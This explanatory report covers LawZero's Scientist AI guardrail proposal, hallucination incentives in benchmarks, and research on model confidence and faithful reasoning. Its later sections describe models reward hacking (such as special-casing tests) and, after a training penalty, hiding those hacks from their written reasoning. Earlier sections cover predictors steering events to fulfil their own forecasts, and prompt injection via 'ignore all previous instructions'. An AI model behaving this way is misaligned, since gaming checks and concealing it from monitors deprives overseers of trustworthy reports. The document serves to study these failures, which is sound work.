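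One value of α will not suit every case, because log-odds measure relative change. Raising the risk from 10% to 36% also produces an excess of about 1.61, although it adds 26 percentage points instead of 0.4. People must also specify which event counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand determined optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They instead describe harm more loosely in ordinary language, and expect the predictor to allow for the description's possible meanings.

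LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives the steps a 55% chance of success, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets "noprediction" instead.

Withholding an answer is a safe default when someone asks about the toxin, but not when a paramedic asks about an antidote. The formal argument assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, and the paper says that cases where it is risky need a separate analysis.

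Small risks can also accumulate. Ten answers could each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9 and all pass at α = 1. If the increases add up, they raise a 0.1% risk to about 89%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, A_safe, on the total increase over a whole deployment. They suggest dividing this total among the answers, but have not worked out how.

### Consequence-invariance

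A forecaster who can affect events can also be accurate by making the forecast come true. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly. An AI system rewarded for its future accuracy could likewise learn to make the world easier to predict.

Consequence-invariance is meant to remove this incentive. Informally, it requires that nothing in training reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. Developers may train the predictor to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, as long as they score those predictions against the fixed dataset and the posterior. They may not choose between saved versions by comparing how the versions perform after release.

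The formal definition imagines reshuffling possible futures. Let σ be any reshuffling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ, whenever both queries are allowed. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to turn σQ into σQ′ as to turn Q into Q′.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. A forecast of 70% for "right" makes the chance of a step to the right 70%, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. A predictor could push the number towards 5 by forecasting "right" as more likely whenever it is below 5 and "left" as more likely whenever it is above. All its forecasts would be correct because each one sets the actual chance, so calibration alone cannot distinguish this steering from harmless prediction.

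Consequence-invariance can stop the predictor from homing in on +5 from every position. Since the prior treats left and right alike, the predictor must give mirrored forecasts in mirrored positions. If it leans right at +3, it must lean left by the same amount at −3, which is away from +5. It can still home in on 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyse.

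The exact posterior is provably consequence-invariant, but a partly trained predictor usually is not, so the requirement applies to the training process. Bengio and colleagues believe developers can build an objective with this property, but say outsiders would find it difficult to check. The requirement also covers only one training run, so a company could still select for consequences between runs by abandoning designs whose forecasts displeased its customers.

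### The safety bound

The central theorem concerns predictors that training has not yet brought all the way to the posterior. It calls a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe compared with never answering. At any point in training,

P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

To define the two factors, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictors are randomly initialized, before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

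The proof assumes that the dangerous share of every band is at most R_shell before training, and that training multiplies it by at most C_bad. No band's share can then exceed C_bad × R_shell after training, and neither can the overall share, which is an average over the bands. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. But the theorem requires only that C_bad be finite. With the same R_shell and a C_bad of one trillion, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee no safety.

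### How small are the two factors?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio's conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* compares this to Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play has about a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning.

The July paper applies the same reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that causing severe harm to 100 healthy users would require the guardrail to approve 100 bad replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of predictors would make all 10,000.

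The figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that a predictor's errors are independent. If a predictor has learned that flattery is harmless, it may approve all 10,000 replies because of that one mistake. If 1% of predictors share the flaw, 1% are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They recognize that such a systematic misunderstanding would be dangerous, but argue that it should be rare.

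The share of dangerous networks also has to be small among accurate predictors. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design protects against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. But a random network would also need extraordinary luck to match the low loss of a trained one, and any that did would already be a capable predictor. Nobody can estimate how many of these capable predictors are dangerous by generating random networks, because almost none would have a loss that low.

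*some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an argument that the dangerous share could be high there. The model that best predicts the data may be one that chooses its outputs for their effects, because such reasoning is more general than a set of rules of thumb. A commenter objects that developers normally fit a predictor to past observations and then extrapolate, rather than putting a finished agent in a box and asking it for forecasts. The objection answers the worry about rewards, but goal-directed reasoning may still be a good way to fit past observations.

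Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would still have to underestimate harm repeatedly, and the training objective penalizes those errors. The penalty could be tiny if the errors affected only a few training queries, so they require developers to give safety questions substantial weight in training.

Go also shows why a small R_shell is not enough. Random play almost never wins, but Go programs win regularly because their training rewards winning, so their equivalent of C_bad is enormous. The case for a small C_bad in Scientist AI is that consequence-invariant training contains no such reward, so it could favour dangerous predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with properties that do affect training.

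An appendix to the July paper gives a more detailed bound for each loss band B:

dangerous share ≤ exp(K_B + K_B^μ + ln N_H − d_B Ψ_B).

K_B measures how much properties visible to the training process help identify dangerous predictors. K_B^μ measures how far the initial networks are already biased towards those predictors, and N_H is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The last term, which makes the bound small, is d_B, the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can vary, multiplied by Ψ_B, a measure of how rare dangerous patterns are.

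In an idealized case, errors point in random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions, 100 of which matter for the harm. On average, 1% of the squared error falls in those 100 dimensions, and the chance that at least 10% does is below 10⁻³¹³. But a neural network's errors may not be spread evenly, and the paper acknowledges that the protection can collapse if they concentrate in harmful directions. It suggests testing whether gradients and similar training information predict which networks have a stand-in for a dangerous property. If this information does predict them, K_B is large.

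Bengio said in April that adding noise to training could help secure the guarantees. The July paper suggests only that noise may reduce C_bad, and leaves the study of its effect to future research.

### Proofs and assumptions

| Step | Status | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved | Follows from the definitions |
| P(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a finite C_bad | Averaging over loss bands |
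| Unwarranted confidence becomes rare with more training | Proved, given convergence to the posterior | Convergence is itself an assumption |
| Factual statements keep their intended meaning on new topics | Assumed | Consistency with paraphrases, measurements and other evidence |
| At least one allowed hypothesis describes the world correctly | Assumed | The generality of language and code |
| R_shell is small | Assumed | The need for coordinated errors |
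| C_bad is small | Assumed | The absence of rewards for consequences |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed | Needs checking for each harm and deployment |

The last assumption affects the others. If the exact posterior were unsafe, predictors very close to it would probably be unsafe too. R_shell could then be close to 1 in the bands that training is meant to reach.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computation, the predictor approaches the posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior, whatever the value of C_bad. The result guarantees nothing about a predictor trained with finite computation.

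### Hidden knowledge and missing knowledge

A capable model might contain information that it does not report. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training such a model to report its beliefs honestly, including those its trainers cannot check. Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honest reporting.

Scientist AI partly avoids this problem by expressing its latent variables in ordinary language, so users can ask whether X is true instead of what a person would say about X. Suppose the system labels a statement "true" if its probability is close to 1, "false" if it is close to 0, and "unknown" otherwise. Bengio argues that at worst it will label something "unknown" that it could have worked out, but that people can trust its "true" and "false" labels if it has enough data and computation. This suits a guardrail, which can refuse whenever the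 answer is "unknown".

A claim that some harm will happen is neither true nor false yet, so Bengio asks instead whether the probability of that harm lies within a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. That question has a definite answer once the prior and the data are fixed. The guarantee still allows the predictor to be confidently wrong on rare queries, and someone who searches for those queries will find them more often than an ordinary user does.

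Some information might never appear in words. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but argue that a goal hidden in the network must either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause coordinated errors, which the safety bound covers. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that R_shell and C_bad are small.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the meanings of latent statements would drift. He proposed checking them against the meanings an ordinary language model gives. This check could detect odd uses of words, but would not show that the predictor's probabilities were right.

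Another problem arises if the posterior misses a hazard. Suppose a new compound has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, but nothing in the data suggests any danger. The posterior might put the risk at 0.1% whether or not the system answers. The excess risk is then zero, so the guardrail releases the recipe. This predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem, because the theorem's definition of danger depends on the posterior and not on what actually happens.

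Bengio's main remedy is to have the system estimate how far it can trust its own probability and reject questions where that trust is low. This helps if the data contain some sign that they are inadequate. Young's two-region example shows that more data of the same kind may contain no such sign. The remaining assurance comes from assuming that one of the allowed hypotheses describes the world correctly. Verifying this assumption for every subject people might ask about would be nearly as hard as proving the system safe.

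### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that affect their own outcomes. An early criticism of Scientist AI was that a predictor which ignored its own influence would describe a world without itself in it. The July version instead treats each released forecast as an action and asks what would happen after it. A forecast q is self-consistent if

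q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" means that the system causes the release instead of merely observing it.

When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, more than one forecast may be accurate. Suppose that publishing an 80% chance of victory for a candidate makes her chance 80%, while publishing 20% makes it 20%. Both forecasts are accurate, so an honest predictor could publish either. In other cases, no forecast is accurate. Suppose that police respond to any burglary forecast of at least 50%, and that their response cuts the chance of a burglary from 60% to 10%. Any forecast of 50% or more then makes the true chance 10%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 60%.

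Bengio and colleagues assign these choices to the scaffold, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. It might choose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest predicted harm, or the least inconsistent one if none fits exactly. A proper scoring rule applied to real outcomes would favour whichever self-fulfilling forecast made the result most certain, but Scientist AI never receives such a score. Somebody still has to write the scaffold's rule for choosing between forecasts of 80% and 20%, and in an election that rule could decide the winner.

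### Agents, competition and time

An honest predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program can use the predictor to estimate how likely each of many actions is to achieve a goal, then carry out the most likely one to succeed. This restores the affordances and goal-directedness that the design was meant to limit.

Bengio now presents this as an advantage. He told 80,000 Hours that his earlier emphasis on non-agentic systems had not communicated the plan well, and that he wants to build a safe agent on the same principles. The main danger is that a planner will search for the guardrail's mistakes. If a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, a planner that tries a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest "hopeless". He proposes using one network both to plan and to judge harm, and training it so that its planning does not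 exploit areas where the harm estimates are uncertain. He says similar mathematics applies, but the July theorem covers only the predictor.

Critics also doubt that Scientist AI could compete. In the comments on 80000_Hours's forum post *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), the user Linch imagines a war in which one army asks an AI where to aim while the other has an AI that aims and shoots by itself. The second army has an advantage even if both systems are equally knowledgeable. Linch sees a similar problem for a company that takes advice from an AI while its rival uses AI for every job.

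Bengio replies that Scientist AI can use the same network designs, hardware and most of the same data as existing models. He expects it to reason better, because models that capture causes work better in new conditions. As a guardrail for another company's agent, a Scientist AI of equal size would roughly double the computation needed. He thinks a smaller one could be enough, since it would specialize in predicting harm. The delay in Linch's example would remain if a person had to approve each shot, and a planner that acts without approval would need the agent guarantees that LawZero has yet to publish.

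Michael Dickens, another commenter, considers the proposal more promising if governments first ban superintelligent AI. Without a ban, he expects many developers to ask Scientist AI how to build a superintelligence but not whether they should. Others might receive an honest warning that their plan has an 88.5% chance of failure and continue anyway, because they fear that someone more reckless would build one first. Bengio agrees that technical safety is not enough and calls for international agreements.

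Time and money are also short. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while Bengio put the cost of training a full-scale model from scratch in the billions. Adapting an existing model would be much cheaper, but would lose the mathematical guarantee. He hopes that an adapted model used as a guardrail will reduce risks soon and gain time to build the full version. That is a reasonable engineering plan, but developers would have to test the guardrail to show that it is safe, as they would with any other.

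### Exclusions and tests

Even if every assumption holds, the guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, such as an owner removing the guardrail. It also leaves out:

- adversarial queries and prompt injection, in which text supplied to a system contains hidden instructions
- agents built on top of the predictor, and groups of interacting predictors
- data or priors that somebody has designed to produce harmful answers

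Contextualization may help with prompt injection. The system would record "ignore all previous instructions" as something somebody wrote, not as an order to follow. LawZero says this needs more study, and it would not stop an attacker who corrupted the tagging process.

The July paper proposes experiments but reports none. Researchers could test whether meanings are stable by comparing answers to factual and communication-act versions of the same claim, then repeating the test with paraphrases and translations. LawZero plans to test honesty and capability by training models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and comparing them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune larger models and see whether deception falls as training continues. Measuring any loss of capability has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most of the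 open-weight models his team tried lost benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to the tests.

Testing R_shell is harder. Researchers could train many predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. If a random sample of 1,000 predictors from one group contained none, however, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the dangerous share of that group was below about 0.3%.

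## Whether stated confidence and explanations show what a model knows

Scientist AI is still mostly a plan. Developers train today's language models differently, first to predict text and then to give answers that score well. Neither stage directly rewards a model for saying how sure it is. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

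### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose the model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. The expected scores are:

Guessing, with right-or-wrong grading: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

Replying "I don't know": 0

Guessing, if a wrong answer costs 3 points: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

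Under right-or-wrong grading, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

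Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If its answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A target of 75% therefore needs a penalty of 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which fits a target of two-thirds.) Examiners can vary t and check whether the model declines more often as the target rises. At a target of 90%, at least nine in ten of the answers it does give should be right. Like the Brier score, this scheme makes honesty the best strategy, although each question reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below the target.

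A model would make some errors even without these exams. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained just to predict that text will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Yet its probabilities can still be well calibrated. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers, and matched it less closely afterwards. A model can therefore have the information it needs to report its uncertainty honestly, even if later training teaches it to bluff.

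Kalai and colleagues show that the grading rewards guessing, but not how much of models' guessing it causes. They did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less.

### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. When it launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

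The benchmark's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The settings differed, with the OpenAI and Anthropic models running at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort.

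The difference matters to users. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 59%, the first also gives about 24 wrong answers, so more than a quarter of its answers are wrong. With a rate of 4%, the second gives about two wrong answers, or 3% of its total. These developers all face much the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, so a range this wide suggests that their training choices also have a large effect.

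A model can have a low rate without knowing what it knows, because declining every question gives a rate of zero. On a 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%. Comparing scores across versions of the benchmark can also mislead. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores although the models had not changed.

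### Training models to predict their own accuracy

AA-Omniscience tests whether a model declines to answer, but a doctor would also like to know how sure it is when it does answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to estimate this, using multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The models had to give their confidence before answering and without written reasoning, so the test covered whether a model knew a fact but not whether it could check an answer it had already given.

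For each question, Yax and colleagues recorded two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy was the probability it gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how far it concentrated its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. With four options, the two measures can come apart completely:

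| Model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 50% on the correct option, 50% on one wrong option | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

The researchers trained the models to predict accuracy, not consistency, and tested them on topics left out of the training. Before training, the models' stated percentages barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every set of questions.

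The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured confidence in different ways. Before training, they asked each model to state a percentage. After training, they used a probe, a small add-on trained for the purpose, to read a number from the model's internal activity. The training also left each model unable to answer questions, so a deployed system would need the original model for answers and the trained copy for confidence.

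For the medical test, the models trained on 18 fields of medicine and then answered questions in three others: ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease. After this training, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was highly confident on many questions that it got wrong almost every time. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, even though its accuracy on many questions was lower than that.

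In arithmetic, the pattern was reversed. The models were trained on eight kinds of problem and tested on a ninth, easy multiplication. Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, so the model gave low confidence on problems it consistently got wrong.

Yax and colleagues suspected that the difference was familiarity, since easy multiplication is much closer to the other sums than eye disease is to surgery. Three further results support this:

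- When they gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, confidence went back to tracking consistency.
- Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less like the training questions.
- During training, the models learned to track consistency early. On science and medicine they learned to track accuracy later, and only for the questions they had trained on.

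The probe might simply have been copying consistency from the end of the network, where the answer probabilities are almost ready. To test this, the researchers retrained everything with the probe halfway through the network. The overall correlation fell to 0.55, and confidence still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

They compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge and accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge. A student can notice her own hesitation on a question in any subject. Her teacher may know that she always confuses two particular verbs, but can't judge her chemistry from that.

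### Why a consistent error looks like knowledge

The model is equally consistent in the first two rows of the table, but it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. A model learns from text that includes false claims, and it can learn them as firmly as true ones. Yax and colleagues conclude that such errors may be impossible to detect from within the model, because it can compare an answer with what it has learned but not with the truth.

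Suppose thousands of web pages give an outdated dose for a drug and only a few give the corrected one. A model trained on those pages may give the outdated dose every time. Asking it ten times and taking the most common answer would not help, because all ten answers would give the same outdated dose.

For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the replies to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several also left out a necessary caveat, describing rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

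A confident report of the old dose would be what Yona and colleagues call an honest mistake, because it matches how consistently the model gives that answer. On unfamiliar topics, the training in Yax's experiment therefore improved the honesty of the reports more than their accuracy. People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Baptiste Caziot and Pascal Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their answers more closely than their accuracy.

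The ten models were small, and the researchers had compressed them to save memory. A larger model that can reason before it answers might notice that two sources disagree about the dose. It could also look the dose up. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

### Words, numbers and "I don't know"

How a model reports its uncertainty also affects how much doubt reaches the reader. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three forms of report using Qwen3-4B, another small open model, and 450 short stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. The model is asked whether it is in the blue box. The pencil could be in the red or the blue box, so the model should express doubt. If the story also rules out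 the red box, the model should be certain.

The model could express doubt by using a word such as "might", answering "I don't know", or giving a confidence score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was reliably certain when it should have been, but it was also often certain in the 300 stories that left the answer open.

| Form of the report | False certainty in open stories | Errors corrected by strengthening the doubt features |
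|---|---|---|
| Words | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

Scores did far worse than words, perhaps partly because of how the prompt was worded. It asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question, so a score of 5 could mean the model was certain that the story didn't settle the answer. The researchers varied the wording for scores only, and the overconfidence remained.

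The last column comes from an experiment by Mazzaccara and colleagues on the model's features, which are recurring patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable idea. They found a small group of features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing 20 of these in stories where the model had correctly expressed doubt cut its success from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 most important certainty features made no difference to its certainty. The researchers infer that the model is certain by default and expresses doubt only when the small group is active enough to override that certainty.

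They then tripled the strength of the 20 doubt features when the model had been falsely certain. This corrected nearly all the errors in words and over a third of the failures to say "I don't know", but just one of the 241 wrong scores. The same internal doubt can evidently produce a "might" or an "I don't know" while hardly affecting the score. Yax and colleagues also found that the percentage a model states when asked is a poor guide, and that a trained probe can read a much better percentage from the model's internal activity.

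Strengthening doubt is not yet a practical fix. The researchers applied it where they already knew the model was wrong, and nobody knows this when a real user asks a question. They also tested one small model with its written reasoning switched off, and they cite earlier work that found less overconfidence in larger models and with written reasoning.

### Stated reasons and actual choices

Like a stated confidence number, an explanation can fail by describing something other than what produced the answer. In a 2026 experiment, researchers had language models choose repeatedly between two profiles, each with several graded attributes. They fitted a statistical model to a language model's earlier choices and used it to work out which attribute best explained each choice. They then compared that attribute with the one the language model said had mattered most.

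Suppose the profiles describe flats, and the language model's past choices imply a weight of 0.9 for each grade of cheaper rent and 0.4 for each grade of shorter commute. Flat A is two grades cheaper, and flat B has a commute three grades shorter. Rent counts 1.8 in favour of A and the commute counts 1.2 in favour of B, so the statistical model predicts A, with rent as the main reason. If the language model chooses A but its explanation gives kitchen size as the main reason, the explanation doesn't match its behaviour.

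The statistical model predicted new choices well, which means the language models were weighing the attributes systematically. But their stated reasons only partly matched the inferred ones. Some mismatches could come from errors in the statistical model, since nobody can observe the true reason directly. The mismatch persisted when the researchers tried other statistical models, hid individual attributes and changed the order of the prompt.

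The choices were artificial, and the experiment did not ask the models to explain their doubts. A doctor should still be wary of a chatbot that says it is unsure "because the scan is blurred". The scan may really be blurred, but something else may have lowered the model's confidence. LawZero's Explainer is an attempt to solve this problem by making the stated reason part of the calculation.

### When training penalizes the written reasoning

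Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning should explain the answer better than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. Developers also read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

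*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures do not describe Argon itself.

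Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

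In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The model may have learned to conceal its shortcuts, or only to take them without writing about them. The figures don't show which, and either way the reader learns less. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

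Indirect pressure can have a similar effect. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added a common penalty for outputs that differ from those the model would have given before training. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. Training did not directly penalize admitting to a hack, but such an admission would presumably have been unusual for the original model.

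Some models can also control the content of their reasoning to a high degree. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because there was no benchmark for it yet. Future models may write down less of their thinking. According to a news report summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra uses a technique that lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step reasoning.

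### What imperfect reports are good for

Even after the accidental penalty, the reasoning in Google's run mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. Suppose that one solution in ten is a hack and that the reasoning never mentions a hack when there isn't one. A solution whose reasoning mentioned no hack then had a 1.2% chance of being one at the start of the run and a 3.9% chance by the end. The risk was about three times as high, but still lower than the 10% for solutions overall. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* likewise found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more hacking than watching only its actions and outputs.

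A reviewer therefore has good reason to look at a model's code if the model writes "I will special-case the tests", but still needs to test the code if the model writes nothing like that.

Confidence scores have a similar asymmetry. Low consistency is a useful warning on almost any subject, because if a question has one correct answer and a model gives several, most of them must be wrong. High consistency is weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially on subjects where the model often repeats the same wrong answer. On the medical questions in Yax's experiment, the ten models gave the correct option an average probability of 54%, so they could have been consistently wrong on many of the questions.

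Training can improve both stated confidence and explanations. In experiments on the penalty that had produced misleading reasoning, applying the penalty only to the final output made the reasoning faithful about half the time. Directly rewarding faithful reasoning raised the figure to nearly 100%. That reward requires a way to recognize faithful reasoning, which is easier in an experiment with a known shortcut than in ordinary use. It also applies to the reasoning itself, as the original penalty did, so a flawed test could teach a model to write whatever passes it.

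Yax and colleagues suggest basing confidence on both consistency, which works across subjects, and a record of the model's past accuracy on familiar subjects. They doubt that any system can know its own limits perfectly, since a complete description of what it knows would take up memory and would itself need describing. But tracking accuracy did catch consistent errors in arithmetic, where the training questions were similar to the test questions.

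If that result carries over to medicine, a hospital could train the confidence score on its own past cases with confirmed diagnoses. The score should then reveal the mistakes the model regularly makes with the hospital's usual patients. For a patient unlike any of them, the score would probably go back to measuring consistency, so the hospital would still need a separate check for unfamiliar cases.

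## Why calibrated probabilities do not guarantee good decisions

Suppose the hospital obtains a system whose forecasts of illness are perfectly calibrated. Calibration gives the doctor a real but narrow guarantee about those forecasts, and the doctor must still decide whom to treat.

### The guarantee

Best-responding to a forecast means treating it as the true probability and choosing the action with the best expected result. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and being without it in the rain is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) from carrying it and 0.9p from leaving it at home. These are equal at p = 0.1, so the best response is to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 10% or more.

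Someone who distrusts the forecaster might do better by reading "10%" as 5%. Swap regret is how much a decision maker loses by following the forecasts as stated, compared with the best reinterpretation in hindsight, where every day with the same forecast must get the same reinterpretation. In the 1990s, Foster and Vohra showed that forecasts are perfectly calibrated if and only if everyone who chooses the best action according to them has zero swap regret, whatever decision they face.

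The proof groups the days by forecast. On all the days with a forecast of v, a person who relies only on the forecast must take the same action. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on a share v of those days, so action a earns an average of

v × u(a, rain) + (1 − v) × u(a, dry),

where u is the payoff. This is exactly the quantity that the best response maximizes. No other action does better on those days, and the same holds for every other forecast, so no reinterpretation can help. For the converse, imagine a person who announces a probability and earns 1 minus its Brier score. Because that score is proper, the best response is to announce the forecast. If the real frequency differs from the forecast, announcing the frequency instead would earn more, so any miscalibration produces regret for this person.

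*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefits of calibration as "no surprises" and "no regrets". The first means that the average loss a user expects from the forecasts matches the average loss that occurs, so a hospital could budget for its mistakes in advance. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes a similar argument for finite sets of predictions and derives the rule of maximizing expected utility as a special case. But nobody can confirm that the forecasts in a finite set matched the frequencies until the outcomes are known.

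### From costs to a threshold

The same reasoning tells a system when to answer a question. Kalai and colleagues' exam rule starts from a threshold and derives the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, start from the penalty, λ, and derive the threshold. An answer with a probability c of being right has an expected score of c − (1 − c)λ, which is at least zero when

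c ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

For example, a penalty of 99 gives a threshold of 99%. The rule is simple enough for ordinary software to apply, but Wang and colleagues found that language models rarely follow it themselves.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the decision threshold for any pair of actions. Let b be the gain from acting rather than holding back when acting is right, and let h be the gain from holding back rather than acting when acting is wrong. Acting is the better choice when the probability that it is right is above h/(b + h). Suppose that treatment always works and carries a loss of 1, while an untreated illness carries a loss of 8. Treating an ill patient reduces the loss by 7, and not treating a healthy one reduces it by 1, so the doctor should treat patients whose chance of illness is above 1/(7 + 1), or 12.5%.

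### Forecasts that separate nobody

We can apply that threshold to 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, using either of two perfectly calibrated systems. The first displays 10% for everyone. The second displays 40% for 200 patients, 80 of whom are ill, and 2.5% for the other 800, 20 of whom are ill.

| Forecasts | Patients treated | Cost of treatment | Cost of untreated illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
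| 10% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
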